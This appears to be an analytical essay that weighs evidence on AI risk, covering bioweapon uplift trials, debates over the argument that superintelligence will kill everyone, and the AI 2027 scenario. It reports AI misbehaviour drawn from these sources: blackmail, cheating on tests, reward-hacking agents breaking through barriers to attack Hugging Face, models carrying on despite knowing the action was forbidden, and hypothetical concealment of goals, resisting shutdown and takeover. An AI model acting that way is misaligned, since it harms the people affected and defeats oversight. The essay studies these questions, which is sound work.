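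Such trials were still rare in July 2025, when Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only Anthropic, out of seven developers, with one. Anthropic had given groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, with or without a version of Claude that had no safeguards. According to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company couldn't rule out dangerous uplift after this and other tests of Claude Opus 4, and released the model under stricter protections. That uncertainty is a reason for caution, but it falls far short of demonstrating that the model provides dangerous uplift.

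### Novices in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest test of practical work, which ran from June to August 2025. Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety filters off. For eight weeks they worked without guidance on five harmless tasks that stood in for the stages of making a virus. The staff who assessed their samples didn't know who had used AI.

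Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before failing. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% of the AI group succeeded compared with 55% of the other group, though even that gap could be due to chance. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 (meaning AI reduced success) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single chatbot.

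So few people finished that "one or two lucky participants can swing the result" (Active Site, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*). The organizers had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the actual rates, a trial of this size would probably miss a true doubling of the odds of success, since it had only a 36% chance of detecting one.

The trial is still evidence against the larger claims. Experts and superforecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would finish. A researcher who helped run the trial wrote in an account published by METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. A tenfold uplift for novices using mid-2025 models now looks very unlikely, but a doubling is still possible.

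The trial's implications for current models are less clear and depend on why the novices failed. Better chatbots might help if the earlier ones misled the novices, but might not help much if the novices lacked manual skill. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) investigated this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, using transcripts and notebooks from one task. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials but only 12 finished the task, which suggested a lack of practical skill. But many of the 56 had also requested several wrong items. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked, so the success rate at the practical stage may have been as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56).

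The 29 may have been the more capable participants, so the higher figure is an upper estimate. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the novices, so the 2025 trial offers little reassurance about current models. Another trial would be needed to show that novices using current models would succeed. METR notes that developers released four new frontier models while the 2025 trial was running, and recommends running such trials about twice a year.

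### Better results on a screen

AI helps much more when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and exercises, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Experts had worked on four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI beat them on three.

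The comparison slightly favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. A low score can also quadruple and still be low. On one test of laboratory troubleshooting, novices with AI averaged 28% and experts 22%, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*. The latest models scored 55–61% working alone, so the novices weren't making full use of what the models could do.

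The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) likewise concludes that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Automation could narrow this difference. In *ABC-Bench*, Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026) found that every AI agent they tested outperformed the median expert on three computer-based tasks, including writing code for a laboratory robot. In three checks, a real robot running code from an OpenAI model assembled DNA correctly. Someone using such a robot would need less manual skill, but would still have to obtain the robot and materials and find a way to do the remaining steps.

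### What developers found in 2026

To test Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a complete laboratory procedure for recovering a known virus. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, significantly fewer than six people with only the internet, but every procedure had at least one. Users of Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, worse than the 5.6 for users of the older Opus 4.5. Because the groups were this small and the conditions differed slightly, modest gaps between models are weak evidence of a real difference.

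In Amazon's test, Gupta and colleagues had people with little scientific training plan attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, some with an unreleased Amazon model and some without. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group they came from. For every kind of weapon in the study, the model sometimes gave expert-level instructions, but the researchers confirmed a material improvement in the plans only for radiological weapons. Expert-level answers evidently don't guarantee a better plan, which is a good reason to distrust warnings based only on the quality of a chatbot's answers.

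In its later system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic wrote that the model's abilities "may cross" its threshold for significantly helping people with basic technical training to make known weapons. In a related exercise on protecting crops from an engineered disease, teams of general biologists with AI did almost as well as teams with specialists. Seven of the nine participants who gave a rating said the task would have been impossible without the model. But those ratings are opinions, and Anthropic ran no teams without AI, so the exercise didn't measure how much the model helped.

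Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a different comparison. It describes a small trial of whether the company's Beam model helped novices more than Kimi K3 did, an open model already available. The results weren't statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Comparing a new model with its rivals is a reasonable way to decide whether one release adds danger. But if every developer does this, each release can look harmless while the total uplift over an ordinary internet search keeps growing.

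### The links that trials can't test

An attack needs someone who wants to carry it out, and trials use paid volunteers. The overall danger depends on two quantities:

expected successful attacks = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds

Trials measure parts of an attacker's chance of success. If AI doubled that chance and also led twice as many people to try, the expected number of successful attacks would quadruple, but no trial would detect the increase in attempts.

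A little evidence about intent comes from Anthropic, which announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have been trying to turn pathogens into weapons, according to the Greek news site enikos.gr, citing a New York Times analysis. Some requests apparently came from state laboratories. This suggests that interest exists, but not that AI created it, and state laboratories already have the skills that novices lack. In the same report, Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, said current chatbots have a relatively limited effect on the danger, but that he expects models built specifically for biology to matter more.

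Nobody can ethically run a trial of mass production or deliberate spread. Olvera argues in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that the number of difficult steps keeps the overall odds low even if AI helps with some of them. If each of seven steps has a 50% chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1%. If AI raised two of the steps to 90%, the total would still be about 2.5%. But if it raised all seven to 70%, the total would be about 8%, ten times the original figure. Moderate help with every step can therefore raise the odds more than excellent help with planning. However, as in Nate Silver's forecast about Trump, anyone who completes the earlier steps is more likely to complete the later ones, so multiplying the separate odds can understate the total.

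Defenses are changing as well. The United States has imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, according to a *Science* article listed by Homeland Security Newswire. Anthropic explains in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it limits its newest Mythos model to vetted organizations. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money, and that RAND recommends several layers of protection because no single safeguard will stop everyone.

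Restrictions on one model achieve less if people can switch to another. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a researcher's test of several models with a legitimate question about clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. All the open models answered, and an expert graded two of the answers at 85%. The safeguard blocked an honest user who had good alternatives, but we can't tell from one harmless question how much open models would help an attacker.

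### A verdict for each link

| Link in the chain | Does AI add danger here? | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting to attack | Unknown | Very weak: a few suspicious requests |
| Finding information and planning | Yes, though the gain varies by task and user | Strong for computer-based tasks, mixed for full attack plans |
| Getting materials | Perhaps, by improving plans | Weak: the laboratory trial supplied the materials |
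| Laboratory work by novices | Little or none with mid-2025 models, possibly more now | Moderate for 2025, weak for current models |
| Laboratory work by trained people | Probably some | Weak: better written procedures, but little testing at the bench |
| Mass production and spread | Unknown | Very weak |
| Overcoming defenses | Depends on the model and the safeguards | Weak |

There is good evidence that AI helps people with parts of the work behind a biological attack, but not that it has already made a successful attack much more likely. The trials don't refute this stronger claim, because the steps they leave out could make the total added danger much higher or lower.

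Even so, the evidence is much better than the evidence for extinction by superintelligence. The models exist, so researchers can compare people who have them with people who don't, and the results can surprise forecasters, as they did in 2025. Researchers can't run such a comparison for superintelligence because nobody has built it. Someone can therefore consistently take bioterrorism seriously while doubting a machine takeover, as Steven Pinker does. Kapoor and colleagues left takeover scenarios out of their framework, calling them speculative. Weaker evidence doesn't make takeover less likely, but any probability assigned to it has to rest more on argument.

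Trials of whether AI helps people plan biological attacks give much weaker support to warnings of extinction than to warnings of smaller attacks. Amazon's study concerned plans for attacks with at least 100 casualties. Someone who warns that AI will help to kill everyone with a virus can cite the trials as evidence about planning, but needs separate evidence that such a virus is possible, that someone would release it, and that no population would survive.

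## Arguments about systems that do not exist yet

Nobody can run a trial of superintelligence, but people have had to judge untestable dangers before. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, American physicists considered whether a bomb might set the atmosphere on fire. They couldn't safely test this, so they calculated how fast nitrogen in the air would release energy by fusing and how fast that energy would escape, and concluded that the reaction would die out.

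The calculation was persuasive because experiments had already tested much of the physics behind it. Tested principles can support an argument about something nobody has observed if they also apply to the new case. With AI, it helps to ask what evidence existing systems provide for each step of an argument, and how far the step goes beyond that evidence. No theory of AI is comparable to nuclear physics, and nobody can calculate from a training method what the resulting system will do once it has far more power. This is a problem for anyone confident of either disaster or safety.

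### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 bestseller is the closest thing to a standard statement of the case for AI doom. Zvi writes in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book persuaded Representative Greg Casar that AI is an existential risk.

Their claim is conditional and has no date. If anyone builds superintelligence with anything like today's methods, they argue, everyone will die. In its strongest form, the argument has six steps:

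1. Human intelligence is not an upper limit. A machine far above it could invent technologies and strategies that people wouldn't anticipate.
2. Engineers don't write a modern AI's goals into it. They use gradient descent, an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a neural network so that its output scores better. They can see which behavior scored well, but not what inside the network produced it.
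3. Training a system to succeed at long, difficult tasks makes it pursue outcomes persistently and work around obstacles.
4. Many different goals would produce the same good behavior in training, and they come apart when the system gains new options. Natural selection favored ancestors who sought out energy-rich food, and their descendants invented ice cream.
5. For almost any goal, a superintelligence could achieve more by taking the resources people live on and by making sure nobody could switch it off. It would kill people as a side effect.
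6. Developers have to get the goals right while the system is too weak to resist correction. If they discover a mistake afterwards, they can't fix it.

None of this requires a machine to hate anyone or to be conscious. The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* disputes the part about consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares write that whether the chess program Stockfish "wants" to win is "between you and your dictionary", and the essay objects that whether a machine really wants something affects what it will do. Stockfish will beat you whether or not it wants anything, which is good evidence that competence doesn't require feelings. But it won't stop you from closing the laptop mid-game, because its calculations concern only the board, so it is no evidence that competent systems will protect their goals from interference. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026 are better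 evidence for that claim, since they worked around barriers to get a higher score.

A reader can find the whole argument plausible, be very worried by it, and still think the title overstates how certain the conclusion is. Someone who thinks each of the six steps is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the conclusion at about 53%. To reach 94%, they would have to be 99% sure of every step.

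### Is the theory testable?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most detailed attack on the book. They run Mechanize, an AI company, and begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world. They mainly object that Yudkowsky and Soares cite almost no machine-learning research to support a theory about machine learning. The chapter on why training goes wrong contains an 800-word conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company. Another third of the book is a story about a fictional AI named Sable.

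They ask for a theory that makes predictions about existing systems, so that observations could count against it. They don't demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, which would be unreasonable.

The nearest thing Barnett and colleagues found was a list in the online appendix to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It includes Claude Opus 4's blackmail, another Claude model's cheating on coding tasks, xAI's Grok calling itself "MechaHitler" and ChatGPT's extreme flattery after an update. Yudkowsky and Soares present these as signs of "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues reply that every item is recognizably human, since Hitler was a person and people also blackmail, cheat and flatter.

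This is a good reply to the description of AI as "alien". It is less reassuring about the danger, because models that learn from human writing could easily pick up human vices, and a machine with ordinary human ambition and overwhelming power could be catastrophic. Barnett and colleagues point out that Yudkowsky and Soares favor making humans more intelligent, so they should presumably also accept a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to humans. That may show an inconsistency in Yudkowsky and Soares's position, but it needn't persuade a reader who would also fear a superintelligent human.

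The two sides disagree most sharply about how much a model's good behavior reveals about its goals. Yudkowsky and Soares call language models "noisy sources of evidence", because developers trained them to sound friendly and many hidden goals could produce a friendly manner. Barnett and colleagues answer that a coworker who brings cookies to the office could also be plotting to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence.

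The comparison relies on our experience with coworkers, who have shared food countless times and hardly any of whom were poisoners. We have no such record for minds more powerful than ours. But Yudkowsky and Soares's point about the many possible goals is also weaker than it sounds, because training doesn't pick a goal at random. If training strongly favors simple, decent motives, it doesn't matter how many sinister ones are conceivable.

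Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, yet they also cite the millions of peaceful conversations people have with AI every day as evidence against it. These criticisms can't both apply to the same version of the theory. The conversations are strong evidence against a version that predicts today's chatbots will plot to kill everyone. But if the theory predicts that weak systems will be pleasant until they have the power to do otherwise, the conversations are about equally likely whether it is true or false, so they are very weak evidence either way.

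Suppose someone retreats to the second version and gives the theory a 20% chance of being true. They think a year of tests has a 60% chance of revealing serious new misbehavior if the theory is true and a 30% chance if it is false. Finding the misbehavior should raise their estimate to 33%, and not finding it should lower the estimate to 12.5%. Anyone who would count a bad result as evidence for the theory must therefore count its absence as at least some evidence against it. Barnett and colleagues accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of breaking this rule for years by explaining each surprise after it happened and never saying in advance what would surprise them. A critic who dismisses every incident as a bug breaks the same rule.

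### Do you get what you train for?

The comparison with evolution is easier to criticize. Barnett and colleagues point out that natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which contain far less information than a brain and nothing that the animal learns during its life. Gradient descent adjusts every connection in the network directly. They think this makes training more like a person's upbringing. Someone who grows up in a culture that condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too, so they think you do get what you train for.

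The writer Robert Wright told Mounk in *Robert Wright on How AI Thinks and Why It Should Worry Us* that training a language model resembles evolution as much as learning. But the argument can hold without the comparison to evolution. Even fine control over a network is control over how well it scores, and the score measures behavior, not motives. The example of upbringing also has a weakness, because children's brains evolved to absorb the rules of the people around them.

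The Hugging Face attack suggests that both sides were partly right. OpenAI blamed it on reward hacking and on training that encourages models to persist. On that account, the agents did roughly what they had been trained to do, but the training had rewarded high scores rather than the honest work OpenAI wanted. So behavior can be predictable from training and still not be what the developer intended. Reward hacking was, however, already a familiar fault. Eight months earlier, Barnett and colleagues had given it as an example when they wrote that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems.

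### One try or many

People made cars and planes safe by building them, watching them fail and fixing the faults. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will stop working for AI. They argue that engineers can test their ideas only on AIs that can't yet kill everyone or resist changes to their goals. Those ideas must then work on the first attempt with a more powerful AI, which must never try to kill us because it would succeed.

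Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They point to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but couldn't take over the world. They argue that AI systems will pass through the same middle range, and that people will be able to spot and correct problems along the way. OpenAI's models became far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company kept releasing models and fixing what went wrong, without anyone discovering a grand solution to alignment. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that if you enslave dragons, it hardly matters how slowly they grow up, because the adults will burn you either way. Barnett and colleagues answer that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether growing up slowly would make them easier to tame.

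Gradual progress doesn't remove the gap, because there would still be a first system strong enough to win, but it does let people practice on systems that are only slightly weaker. There are two separate worries about how well the lessons would carry over. The first is that the next system might be much more capable than the last, which slow progress makes less likely. The second is that a system might behave differently once it knows it could win. Slow progress does little to address this, because every weaker system would have behaved well. The lower attack rates of newer Claude models in the UK replays look like a success for patching, but they don't remove the second worry, since the models may have recognized the test.

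Microsoft is also a more comforting example than it should be, because the company consists of people who can resign, leak documents or testify against it. In the transcripts that METR's team searched, none of the agents attacking Hugging Face alerted a human.

### Worldviews and missing evidence

Barnett and colleagues end by comparing the book to theology, citing its untestable claims about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings" and its choice between salvation and extinction. In Vox, Sigal Samuel similarly argued that Yudkowsky and Soares offer a worldview rather than an argument. A worldview affects what a person counts as evidence, which helps explain why the same book persuades some readers and not others. But the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's project also had a worldview, in which the world usually changes slowly. Pointing out that someone has a worldview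 doesn't show that it is false, and readers can still check each step of the argument.

In a 2025 paper, Mohamed El Louadi compared the steps in the argument with the record of actual AI systems. He objects that nobody has observed sustained recursive self-improvement, or misalignment that is both lethal and impossible to correct. This matters because it leaves the last steps of the argument resting on theory alone. But the absence of these things counts against the theory only if it predicted them by now. Yudkowsky and Soares make a claim about what superintelligence would do, and the lack of superintelligence in 2025 is little evidence for or against it.

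Accepting only direct observation as evidence can be a mistake. Yudkowsky has used the example of a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones. Every payment so far is empirical evidence that the scheme pays. An accountant who understands where the money comes from will still expect the scheme to collapse, and is right to trust that understanding over the past payments.

So a good theory can outweigh a clean record, but the accountant has advantages that Yudkowsky and Soares lack. Other Ponzi schemes have collapsed, and the accountant can inspect the books. Nobody has observed a superintelligence, and nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from the numbers inside it. Steven Pinker, in remarks reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), had complained of people who pile one dubious assumption on another in "a chain of abstract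 reasoning". Yudkowsky and Soares's argument is weak where its steps have no tested support, and in the book those are mainly the steps about how goals change as power grows. Its length and abstraction don't make it wrong, since the atmospheric calculation was abstract too.

### Pinker against Alexander: is intelligence one thing?

On September 20, 2026, Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction from AI between one in five and one in three, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), calling formal debates "a spectator sport, not an epistemic tool", and set out his objections in writing. Alexander replied with an open letter, and on November 23 Pinker published a much longer essay. The exchange is useful because both men write carefully and agree on a great deal, which makes their remaining disagreements easier to find.

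Alexander answers Pinker's objection that intelligence isn't a single quantity by arguing that mental abilities tend to go together. People who do well on one kind of test usually do well on others, a pattern psychologists call *g*. Researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. For AI, he cites work by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on tests ranging from grammar to software engineering.

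Alexander also cites a joke paper from 2017. *On the Impossibility of Super-Sized Machines* "proves" that no machine could be larger than a human, on the grounds that size is not a single quantity. A snake, for example, is long but not tall, yet a cruise ship is still plainly bigger than a person. Alexander accepts that AI is currently better than people at some things and worse at others, but he expects it to keep improving until it surpasses them even at its weakest skills.

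This answers the objection that "smarter than humans" is meaningless, but it doesn't establish how far progress will go. Alexander concedes that improvement will level off eventually and says there is no good argument that this will happen just below human level. That is fair, but it doesn't show that AI will get far beyond human level.

The reply also does little to answer Pinker's point about the need for experiments. Alexander mentions that an OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The result is impressive, but mathematics doesn't require laboratory experiments. In the biology trials, AI helped novices much more with computer exercises than with growing cells. If the same is true of superintelligence, it could be brilliant at hacking and persuasion and still have to wait weeks for an experiment. That would slow down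 some routes to catastrophe but leave open those that need only computers.

Warnings often compare humanity to gorillas, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species. Notes from the Circus' *The Gorilla Is Not an Argument* also points out that this comparison only illustrates helplessness. It doesn't show which of a machine's abilities would give it power over people who resist, and being superior in one respect doesn't guarantee that power.

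### Would it want power?

In 2022, Pinker mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination", a line quoted in the comments on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*. He argues that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, while the urge to dominate is a particular goal that evolution gave to some animals and that nobody has to build into a machine. According to IT之家's Chinese news report *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, he repeated the point in September, saying that stories such as the "paperclip maximizer", an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate.

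The usual answer is instrumental convergence, which applies even to a system that doesn't care about status. Drew Clark writes in *Instrumental Convergence and Machine Morality, in Washington and Silicon Valley* that the idea "only requires competence aimed at a goal". Several commenters on the 2022 debate loved Pinker's books and were dismayed that he seemed not to know the argument.

This reply answers the claim that AI would need a lust for power, but it doesn't answer a narrower objection. Notes from the Circus accepts that a system with a fixed goal might resist shutdown, but points out that this doesn't show that any particular model has a stable goal, or that it could defeat every attempt to restrain it. Goals also differ in how much power they require, and an agent that only wants to pass one test has little use for vast resources. A defender who argues from instrumental convergence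 to extinction has to show that companies will build systems with goals that are both lasting and nearly unlimited. This is not far-fetched, since companies have commercial reasons to want agents that work for months without giving up, but it is a claim about what companies will build and doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

### Would it misunderstand us?

Pinker raised another objection in his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*. To him, the paperclip story seems to require a machine that is intelligent enough to conquer the world but doesn't realize that its owner didn't want to be turned into paperclips. He argued that a system that intelligent would understand what people meant.

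It probably would understand the instruction, but that doesn't mean it would follow it. In both the Hugging Face attack and the UK replays, models often recognized that an attack was forbidden or harmful and went ahead anyway. Greater intelligence would not obviously have helped, because the models had already recognized the problem. *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satirical scorecard in Rand's voice, attributes to Alexander the view that a machine can have goals beyond what its builders intended, which is the right reply to Pinker's point about stupidity.

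The paperclip story also assumes a machine obsessed with a single goal, as IT之家 notes. In *Screaming in a windowless van*, the writer Andrew Brown gives a technical reason to doubt that this fits current AI. He argues that the story suits older systems that learned by chasing a numerical reward, and that these systems worked well only in small worlds such as board games and video games. Language models learn from text and don't have a reward in the same sense.

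This argument was stronger a few years ago. Developers now take language models and train them further with rewards for completing tasks, and OpenAI blamed this kind of training for the Hugging Face attack. Neither the paperclip maximizer nor a chatbot that only predicts the next word is a good picture of current agents, which combine a broad knowledge of human values learned from text with a habit of pursuing scores learned in later training.

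### Safety without doom

According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly controlled AI agents seriously, and admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He wants careful engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control. In the subtitle of *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) promises to explain "the difference between AI safety and AI doom". Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, makes a similar distinction after an OpenAI agent broke into a Medicare portal. Korman argues that the real danger is mundane and that AI companies make it worse by fixating on "a coming machine god".

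The distinction between safety and doom is useful when someone cites a mundane incident as proof of extinction, but it is harder to apply to causes. An agent that breaks through a barrier to finish its task is a security problem today, and Yudkowsky and Soares expect the same behavior to become fatal in a stronger system. In practice, the distinction depends on a prediction that ordinary engineering will keep working as AI improves. Pinker needs to defend that prediction, just as Barnett and colleagues do, because giving safety and doom different names doesn't show that it is correct.

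Robbins writes that Pinker regards machines' dependence on people for chips and electricity as insurance against an apocalypse. Alexander expects people to hand over control themselves. If Alexander is right, this protection would gradually disappear as people let AI run more of the factories and power stations because it does so cheaply and well. His argument answers Pinker's point in principle, but the risk then depends less on the nature of intelligence than on how much control governments and companies would give away, and whether they would keep a means of taking it back.

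Pinker opens the November essay with the ending of *AI 2027*, the scenario Alexander co-wrote, in which an AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons and drones hunt down the survivors. A reader who finds that story absurd has rejected only one detailed route to extinction, and Alexander's general claim doesn't depend on it.

### Who has to prove what

In September, Pinker called most doomer scenarios "preposterous". In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who teaches at Stanford, told Mounk that extinction by AI is in the same category as aliens landing tomorrow. If they are right, anyone who disagrees bears a heavy burden of proof under the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence.

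The maxim is sound. By Bayes' rule, someone who initially gives a claim a 1 in 1,000 chance needs evidence 999 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false to reach even odds, while someone who starts at 1 in 10 needs evidence only 9 times as likely. But the maxim doesn't provide a starting probability, which is what people disagree about.

People usually decide what is extraordinary by comparing it with something else. In an essay adapted from *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker lists robots that enslave us among doomsday fears such as overpopulation and resource shortages. A reader commenting at Human Progress compares AI with knowledge that earlier generations feared, and concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who think intelligence has become too dangerous to pursue. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI with the arrival of a more capable species. Kaplan's comparison with aliens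 is the least helpful, because companies are spending money to build AI and none are spending money to bring aliens here.

Each comparison has some merit. Failed prophecies are a good reason to distrust prophets, although nobody would have survived to record a correct prophecy of extinction. New technologies have mostly made people better off, but few of those technologies could make plans. No neutral authority can choose between these comparisons, so anyone who calls a claim extraordinary should say what they are comparing it with and why.

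The argument about the burden of proof also confuses what to believe with what to do. Neither side's belief should be accepted by default. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 0.1% is claiming to be 99.9% sure that it won't happen. That may be justified, but it is a very confident forecast about machines nobody has built, and it needs more support than "you haven't proved otherwise."

When deciding what to allow, it is reasonable to ask for more evidence from whoever wants to impose a risk on others. A drug company has to show that a medicine is acceptably safe before selling it, even if nobody has proved that it is deadly. By the same standard, a company that wants to build superintelligence should have to explain why it expects to stay in control. The physicists who considered whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere did the calculation instead of dismissing the idea as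 extraordinary.

This can't mean proof of absolute safety, which no technology could provide. People who issue warnings also have to support their claims. As Notes from the Circus puts it, "Uncertainty can justify precaution. It cannot do the work of every missing premise." A worldwide ban, for example, would also have serious consequences, including the loss of medicines that AI might have helped to find, so its supporters have to argue that it would work and that the danger is serious enough to justify it.

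### Three questions for either side

Pinker told Alexander that if they were going to bet, they should bet on predictions that somebody could verify. The same demand is a good way to test any argument about future AI. Ask what it predicts before the catastrophe or the happy ending arrives, what finding would change its defenders' minds, and whether they have an explanation ready for every possible outcome. The main arguments in this dispute imply answers, even where nobody has written them down:

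| Argument | What it should predict | What should weaken it | The excuse to watch for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares: training can't reliably produce the goals we want | Good behavior will break down as systems gain new powers | Good behavior that lasts through several large jumps in ability, with tools that can read a model's goals and find nothing hidden | "It's only pretending" |
| Barnett and colleagues: developers can fix problems as they arise | Each serious fault will become rarer in later versions | A dangerous fault that survives repeated repairs or grows with ability | "The next version will fix it" |
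| Pinker: capable AI remains a controllable tool | Competent safeguards will hold even for much stronger agents | Agents in ordinary use that seize resources and resist shutdown despite such safeguards | "That's a safety problem, not doom" |
| Alexander: AI will pass humans across the board | Weak skills will keep improving along with strong ones | Several generations with no progress on important weaknesses | "Wait for the next model" |

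The excuses can be true. A model may be pretending, and the next version may fix the fault. They become a problem when someone uses them every time, because the argument then fits any outcome and can't be used to predict one.

The claim that a model is only pretending is the hardest to deal with, because a perfect pretender and an honest system would behave identically until the day it mattered. More friendly conversations or tests of the same kind can't tell them apart. Researchers have begun to plant hidden goals in models and then check whether safety training removes them or whether colleagues who haven't been told what they are can find them. If those methods reliably caught planted goals in strong models and then found none in ordinary ones, Yudkowsky and Soares would have much less reason to treat good behavior as an act. Repeated failures to find planted goals would leave Barnett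 and colleagues with much less reason to take good behavior at face value.

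## Scenarios, forecasts and track records

Few warnings about AI are as easy to test as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story of the following five years, with dates and figures that can be checked against events. Many readers mistook it for a single confident prediction, which is easy to do with any detailed story about the future.

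### Why detail persuades

In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked some professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked others how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would break off. The second group gave the higher probability. That can't be right, because relations break off in every future where both events happen. But the invasion supplied a reason for the break, and people tend to judge how likely a story is by how well its parts fit together.

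Take an invented story about AI. A company automates its own research, a foreign government steals the resulting system, both countries refuse to slow down, the system hides its goals from its testers, and it then takes over the power grid. Suppose each of these five details is 70% likely, given the ones before it. The chance that all five happen is

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 17%

With ten such details it would be under 3%, though the story would probably be more gripping.

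The 17% is the probability of this whole scenario, not of its outcome, because people could lose control of AI without any theft or attack on the power grid. Readers can find out which details the outcome depends on by changing them one at a time and checking whether it could still happen.

Picking the most likely event at every point doesn't solve the problem, because the resulting story would contain too few drastic events. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland gives the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any month. The best guess for each month is that it won't happen, yet over three years there is about a two in three chance that it will happen at least once.

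Scenarios are still useful, because writing one forces people to explain how each event leads to the next. Kokotajlo's team tried for a while to write an ending in which the world slowed down long enough to solve alignment properly, but couldn't find political events leading there that seemed realistic. Their failure is informative even if you reject all their dates. A scenario also gives critics something definite to disagree with. Lifland had hoped that more critics would write good scenarios themselves.

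### One story with two endings

In *AI 2027*, AI agents are clumsy in mid-2025 but keep getting better at programming. By early 2026, AI software is advancing 1.5 times as fast with their help. In early 2027 China steals the leading model from OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and by December recursive self-improvement has produced superintelligence. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging alignment research, someone leaks the evidence to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

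In the "race" ending, the company carries on. The misaligned AI builds robot factories until it no longer needs people, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer design and people keep control, partly through luck. The team thought the race ending was more likely. It wrote the slowdown ending to explore what success would take, and because it worried that a single ending would make it look overconfident.

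The story makes the killing seem more certain than Lifland thinks it is. He told AXRP that he puts the chance that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone below 50%, because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources. He recalled that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

The year in the title was roughly the team's modal year, the year in which it thought AI was most likely to overtake people at nearly all intellectual work. A modal year can still be unlikely. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to the years before 2027, 18% to 2027, 15% to 2028, 10% to 2029 and 7% to 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% over later years. The modal year is 2027, even though there is an 82% chance that it happens in some other year. The median, the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, is 2030.

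When *AI 2027* came out, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Scott Alexander, who had rewritten the drafts to make them more engaging, suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers treat the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". This means that about four-fifths of the futures the team could imagine were slower.

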